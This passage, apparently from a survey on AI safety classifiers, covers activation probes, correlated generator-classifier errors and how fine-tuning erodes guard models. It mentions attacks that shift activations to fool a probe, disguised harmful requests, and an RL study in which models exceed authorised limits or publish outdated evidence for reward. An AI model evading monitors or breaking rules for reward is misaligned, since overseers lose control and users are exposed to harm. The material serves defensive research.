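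They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier and kept the original for the chatbot. They compared all of these with separate guard models by measuring detection at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

| Classifier | Added computation | Cost of a separate model with similar detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on averaged values | 0.1% | Less than 0.6% |
| Probe with moving average | 0.1% | Between 2% and 9% |
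| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About 25% |

Compute is given relative to running the chatbot. The 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative, because the true figures depend on confidential details of the models.

Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. The partly retrained classifiers also had a much higher loss on data like their training data than fully trained models that did equally well on the test attacks. Cunningham and colleagues think the large model's features generalise better to unfamiliar prompts. Kumar and colleagues' theory would predict something similar, since features that never change cannot become distorted, but the fully retrained model did slightly better here.

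A small classifier can also screen prompts for a large one. If one retrained layer passes 5% of harmless prompts on to a classifier as large as the chatbot, the average compute per harmless prompt is 4.25% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 9%, of what the large classifier uses. In the experiments, such combinations used less than a tenth of the large classifier's compute with no significant loss of detection.

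The safety labels never change the layers that write the answers, so none of this is joint training. Cunningham and colleagues considered training the chatbot itself to classify, but decided against it because it might have had side effects on the chatbot's other work and would have made the classifier harder to update separately.

Anthropic has since built probes into a production system. The system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines linear probes with separate classifiers, and first screens all traffic with classifiers that need little computation. The paper reports that it used a fortieth of the computation of a baseline that reads whole exchanges, and refused 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no one got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, also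 from Anthropic, reports that the added computation fell from 23.7% for the company's first system to about 1%. These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how well the probes would do alone.

### When the writer and the judge make the same mistake

When a chatbot and its safety classifier share features, both can fail because of the same error. For example, if the shared layers represent a dangerous dose of a drug as an ordinary one, the chatbot may recommend that dose and the classifier is likely to approve the recommendation.

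The risk depends on how often the text generator and the classifier fail on the same attacks. If a certain kind of attack gets a harmful answer 10% of the time and the classifier misses 10% of those attacks, 1% get through when the errors are independent, but up to 10% can get through when the same flaw causes both. None of these studies measured that overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that two classifiers in sequence sometimes beat the stronger one alone, which they attributed to uncorrelated errors.

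Sharing a network with the chatbot may help a safety classifier catch disguised requests. If a user asks for a "cake recipe" and means instructions for growing anthrax, the chatbot must work out what the words stand for before it can give those instructions. That information must then be somewhere in its activations, where a probe could find it, while a smaller, separate guard model might miss the code.

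Deliberate attacks on the shared layers are a more serious worry. An attacker could look for wording that gets the model to answer and also shifts its activations so that the probe classifies the exchange as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that probes might be less robust to direct attack because they are part of the model under attack. Their test could not settle this, because the attackers were targeting other models and had no access to the probes.

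Separate networks can share errors too if they start from the same weights. Cobbe and colleagues' verifiers did slightly better when they started from the generator than from the original language model, so similarity to the generator helped on ordinary solutions. But when the verifier chose among more than 400 solutions, accuracy began to fall, because the search increasingly found wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. A classifier with a different base model and different training data is less likely to make the same errors, which is a reason to combine probes with external classifiers even when the probes alone seem accurate enough.

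## What later capability training does to safety performance

Developers usually keep training a model after it has learned to classify harm or refuse dangerous requests. They may teach it medicine or law, or train it to follow instructions better. If the new data contain no safety examples, the training objective no longer includes the safety loss, so nothing corrects changes that worsen safety performance.

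Later capability training can damage safety performance even when the two tasks don't conflict. Suppose a program scores comments as a × insults + c × exclamation marks. The safety stage trains on one comment, with one insult and no exclamation marks, labelled 1. This sets a to 1 and leaves c at 0. The later stage also trains on one comment, with one insult and one exclamation mark, labelled 3. Joint training would find a = 1 and c = 2, the only weights that bring both losses to zero. Training on the later example alone instead ends at a = 2 and c = 1, because the gradient is the same for both weights and each rises by 1. The program now fits the new example perfectly but scores a plain insult at 2 instead of 1.

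### Guard models after ordinary instruction training

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, researchers fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset with responses from an older OpenAI model. The guard models were WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian, a 2-billion-parameter model from IBM. Each then responded to 20 harmful prompts, and the researchers identified refusals by keyword.

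They also measured how well the models' internal representations separated harmful from harmless prompts. Their separation score is the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless representation, divided by the sum of the spreads within the two groups. A second measure, CKA, compares how the prompts are arranged relative to one another before and after fine-tuning. It is 1 if the arrangement is unchanged and 0 if none of it remains.

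| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Separation before | Separation after | CKA after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 15% | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.83 |

Only Granite Guardian collapsed. WildGuard's refusals fell from seven to one, although its separation score rose slightly. Llama Guard 3's refusals rose from one to three, so it became safer by this measure. The paper describes its results as complete only for Granite Guardian and reports results on larger sets of harmful prompts only for WildGuard.

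Counting refusals is a poor way to test a classifier. A guard model should write a verdict such as "unsafe", which need not include a refusal. Even before fine-tuning, 90% of Llama Guard 3's responses counted as neither refusing nor complying. The larger test of WildGuard has the same weakness, because it uses the model as a chatbot and measures how many of its responses another guard model classifies as harmful. That share rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. The paper gives no F1, AUC or detection rate for the verdicts themselves, so we don't know how much worse the three models became at classification.

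Granite Guardian's zeros also need checking, because the distance between the two averages and the similarity to the original representation fell to exactly zero as well. All of these values would be zero if the fine-tuned model produced zeros for every prompt, as might happen after a numerical failure. Such a complete loss is surprising after only about 190 training steps with a rank-8 LoRA adapter. The paper instead argues that specialised guard models keep their knowledge of safety in a few fragile directions. Repeating the run with other seeds would help to decide between these explanations.

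### Responses that the model wrote itself

Martin and Roger's classifiers kept most of their accuracy through a far longer stage of instruction training, in which the model itself wrote the responses. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether the source of the responses matters. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the questions from Alpaca and from Dolly, another public instruction dataset. One version learned the datasets' own responses, and the other learned responses the Llama model had written. They then counted how many of 440 harmful requests each version fulfilled.

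Training on the datasets' responses made the model much more willing to fulfil harmful requests, while training on its own responses had only a small effect. After one pass through the Dolly questions with its own responses, the model fulfilled slightly fewer harmful requests than before. The questions and the training procedure were the same, so the difference must come from the responses. It is unclear how much safety training the model had initially, because Fraser and colleagues describe it as instruction-tuned but their footnote links to the base version.

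Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a likely explanation based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

Here p(y) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to response y, q(y) is the original model's probability, and the sum runs over all responses. Suppose the original model gives two equally good responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If fine-tuning doesn't change these probabilities, the divergence is 0. If it makes them equal, the divergence is 0.51, and if the model learns to write only the second response, the divergence is 2.3. Training on another writer's responses can therefore cause a large divergence even when those responses are no better than the model's own.

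Shenfeld and colleagues found that the amount a model forgets depends on this divergence, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence small, whereas fine-tuning on fixed responses can move the model arbitrarily far from the original. *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* reports that using the model's own correct responses halved the loss of general performance. None of these studies compared fine-tuning the same guard model on its own responses and on responses from another source, which would show whether Granite Guardian's collapse depended on where the responses came from.

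### Recognising harm and acting on it

A chatbot that starts to answer dangerous requests may have stopped recognising them, or may recognise them and answer anyway. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, looked for this distinction inside the 8-billion-parameter chatbot Llama 3. They computed two directions in its representation. The first is the difference between the average internal values for harmless and for harmful prompts. The second is the difference between the averages for responses that comply with a harmful request and responses that refuse it. In the middle layers, the two directions were nearly at right angles, so the model can change along one without changing much along the other.

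After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model's activations for harmful prompts moved a long way towards compliance, but only slightly towards "harmless" along the direction for recognising harm. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate groups when Zhang and colleagues plotted them. They conclude that the model still recognised harm but had become more compliant. The evidence for recognition is a plot from one model. Comparing a classifier's AUC before and after fine-tuning would have been a stronger test.

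The change in behaviour was large. On a set of direct harmful requests, the share of harmful responses from the newer Llama 3.1 rose from 11% to 62% after training on 10,000 Alpaca examples, and to 81% with Dolly. With the same Alpaca examples, Llama 3 rose only from 13% to 24%. (Several of the paper's Dolly results for Llama 3 and for a Qwen model are identical to two decimal places, so at least one set is probably wrong.)

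These results are weak evidence of how well the models would classify safety. A chatbot that answers every dangerous request might still label all of them correctly if asked to. A linear probe on the chatbot might also keep working, as probes did in the earlier tests of further training, though its threshold might need adjusting.

WildGuard's results are consistent with a model that still represents the difference between harmful and harmless prompts but no longer uses it in its written verdicts. If so, retraining only the output layer might make the verdicts accurate again. That would not work if the representation itself had collapsed, as it seemed to in Granite Guardian, because the output layer would have no such difference to use.

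### When later data resemble the safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that later training damages safety more when its data resemble the safety data, even though related tasks often help each other in joint training. They trained Llama 2 models on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples, which paired harmful prompts with the responses of a safety-trained chatbot. Some models got the safety examples whose representations were most similar to those of the later data, others got the least similar, and others got a random selection. The later data were either Alpaca or SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries.

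The table shows the percentage of harmful responses from models trained on 5,000 safety examples. For the most and least similar examples, the values before later training are averages over four later datasets.

| Model size | Stage | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | Before later training | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 7 billion | After Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
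| 7 billion | After SAMSum | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 13 billion | Before later training | 16.7 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| 13 billion | After Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| 13 billion | After SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |

Much of the 10.3-point gap in the last row, which the paper emphasises, may have another cause, because the larger models already differed by about 6 points before the later training. The smaller models are a cleaner test because they started out almost equal, and their gaps were 5.0 and 3.3 points. When the later data were harmful, the gap reversed in one comparison of the smaller models. The number of safety examples mattered more than their similarity. After later training on Alpaca, the smaller model gave 55% harmful responses if it had been trained on no safety examples and 32% if it had been trained on all 7,700.

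If the effect is real, it doesn't contradict the idea that related tasks help each other. In joint training, the safety loss still corrects changes to the features that both tasks use. In sequential training, later data that use those features change them more than unrelated data would, and the safety loss is no longer there to correct the changes. In the example with insults and exclamation marks, the later stage changed the weight for insults only because its comment contained an insult. Two texts can also have similar representations but call for different behaviour, such as a refusal in the safety data and a helpful list in the later data. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that overfitting to a narrow kind of data causes the effect, but their experiments don't distinguish this from the other possibilities.

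The kind of later task matters too. In *Multitask Mayhem* (2024), Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 1,000 harmless examples of one task at a time, then sent it about 50 harmful requests of each kind and measured how many it answered.

| Later training | Harmful text | Harmful code | Harmful translation | Harmful classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 39% | 29% | 80% |
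| Summaries | 0% | 33% | 43% | 69% |
| Code | 4% | 90% | 100% | 91% |
| Translation | 0% | 26% | 98% | 91% |
| Classification | 0% | 37% | 69% | 87% |

Training on translation made the model answer nearly all the harmful translation requests but fewer of the harmful code requests, which fits the idea that later training does the most damage to safety behaviour on similar tasks. Training on code had a much broader effect, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. Testing only requests for harmful text would have shown almost no change. The last column is harder to interpret because classifying a hateful statement can be the right response for a moderation tool.

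### How much safety scores vary

Small differences like those in Hsiung and colleagues' smaller models may be due to chance. Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety scores vary when only unimportant details of the experiment change. They used two base models and two datasets, repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds, and saved the model after every pass through the data.

In the most extreme case, Llama models fine-tuned on Dolly for four passes fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the harmful requests, depending only on the seed and on chance in generating the responses. Scores also varied across five tests of the same model, usually more after fine-tuning than before. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, increased the average score for the Llama models but made no clear difference for the Mistral models.

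Every combination of model and dataset became substantially more harmful after fine-tuning, so a jump from 11% to 62% is unlikely to be chance, but a gap of 3 to 5 points between single runs may well be. The guard models were tested on only 20 prompts, so Llama Guard 3's rise from 5% to 15% is a difference of two responses and provides almost no evidence of a real change.

A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure how harmful a response is. In one example from Fraser and colleagues, two fine-tuned models were both counted as fulfilling a hateful request, though one response was essentially harmless and the other was highly toxic.

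### Mixing in safety data or adding a KL penalty

The obvious remedy is to mix safety examples into the later data, so that the later stage trains jointly on safety and the new task. Hsiung and colleagues tried this with safety examples equal to 3% of the data. For the smaller model that had first seen all 7,700 safety examples, this reduced harmful responses from 32% to 22% after training on Alpaca and from 30% to 3% after training on SAMSum, with little change in usefulness. Jan and colleagues found that an existing safety dataset, which covered only text generation, usually failed to reduce harmful answers to translation and classification requests. A new dataset covering all four tasks worked better.

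In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested mixing under harder conditions. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They wanted the model to learn the advice without this wider bad behaviour. The task stood in for any training that is useful in one setting but harmful if it spreads. They had about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers to protect the model's general behaviour.

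Adding these examples to the training data did not help, and general behaviour got slightly worse. Giving them more weight did help, but the model then learned the medical task less well. A KL penalty gave a better trade-off:

L = L_task + λ × KL divergence from the original model on the safety prompts

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty starts at zero and grows only when the model's probabilities move away from the original ones, so it protects the original behaviour without teaching a new style. Mixing instead trains the model to write one particular response to each safety prompt, even if it already responded well with different wording. This difference may have mattered here, because the responses in the safety examples did not come from the model.

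DPO did about as well as the KL penalty. In a second experiment, a small Gemma model learned arithmetic from data in which the user was always right, and it began to agree with users who were wrong. The penalty again looked promising, but gradient projection gave the best trade-off. The uncertainty over six seeds was large. Both experiments used data with an obvious bias, so they don't show how the methods would compare after ordinary instruction training.

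The safety examples also have to cover the right subjects. In the arithmetic experiment, only examples about the same kind of sum stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers to those sums. Azarbal and colleagues studied this further with an artificial task, in which a model learned to choose a colour from a word and the position of a point. When they reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding one word from another category, with its correct colours, usually restored accuracy on that word and little else. With five words, the benefit often spread to other categories, but words about negative emotions recovered slowly. Those words are the closest in meaning to the ones that changed, which fits the finding that later training does the most damage to what it resembles.

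Two other remedies filter the training data or constrain the representation. Zhang and colleagues removed the 20% of later training examples that they predicted would raise compliance most. This cut Llama 3.1's rate of harmful responses after training on Alpaca from 62% to 33%, still three times the original rate. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* proposes penalising changes in the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts. With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the test prompts after fine-tuning, and its CKA was 0.98. But the researchers computed the penalty on the same prompts they used to measure the separation, so the CKA may overstate how well the protection generalises.

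### Safety that carries over in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the reward can favour unsafe behaviour, and a tendency to stay close to the original model is then not enough to prevent it. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to do simulated work under stated rules. In one task, the model repairs a product and publishes evidence that it passes inspection, but it can earn more reward by publishing outdated evidence. In another, it allocates resources and can earn more by exceeding its authorised limit. These tasks test whether a model obeys rules while it works, not whether it can classify harm.

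One version trained on the repair task for the task reward alone. Another lost 1 point of reward whenever it broke a rule, so it learned the task and the rules together. Shen then tested both on resource tasks that neither had trained on. A violation is profitable if it earns more than any permitted strategy could.

| Outcome in 62 attempts | Untrained model | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
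| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profitable violations | 20 (32.3%) | 28 (45.2%) | 17 (27.4%) |
| Attempts with any violation | 39 | 46 | 39 |

The penalty on one task reduced profitable violations on the other from 45.2% to 27.4%, mostly because training for the task reward alone had increased these violations. Compared with the untrained model, the model trained with the penalty committed only three fewer profitable violations and broke a rule in just as many attempts. The rules learned on the repair task thus mainly prevented capability training from making the model worse elsewhere. With a higher limit, the model trained with the penalty also did slightly more useful work than either of the others, so its lower violation rate didn't come from doing less work.

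Shen found a clearer improvement in another experiment, which trained models on two resource tasks and tested them on releasing products while the evidence requirements kept changing. The model trained with the penalty completed the work without a violation in 89% of attempts, compared with 53% for the model trained without it and 67% for the untrained model. Each condition used one fixed model, so these figures don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

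The timing of the penalty also seems to matter. On a task that limited the number of requests to an outside service, a model trained with the penalty from the start broke a rule in 4 of 48 attempts, compared with 36 of 48 for one trained on the task reward alone. When Shen added the penalty only after training on the task reward, the model still broke a rule in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 after continued training without it. The test cases and the amount of training differed between the two comparisons, so the difference between 4 and 34 does not precisely measure the effect of the delay.
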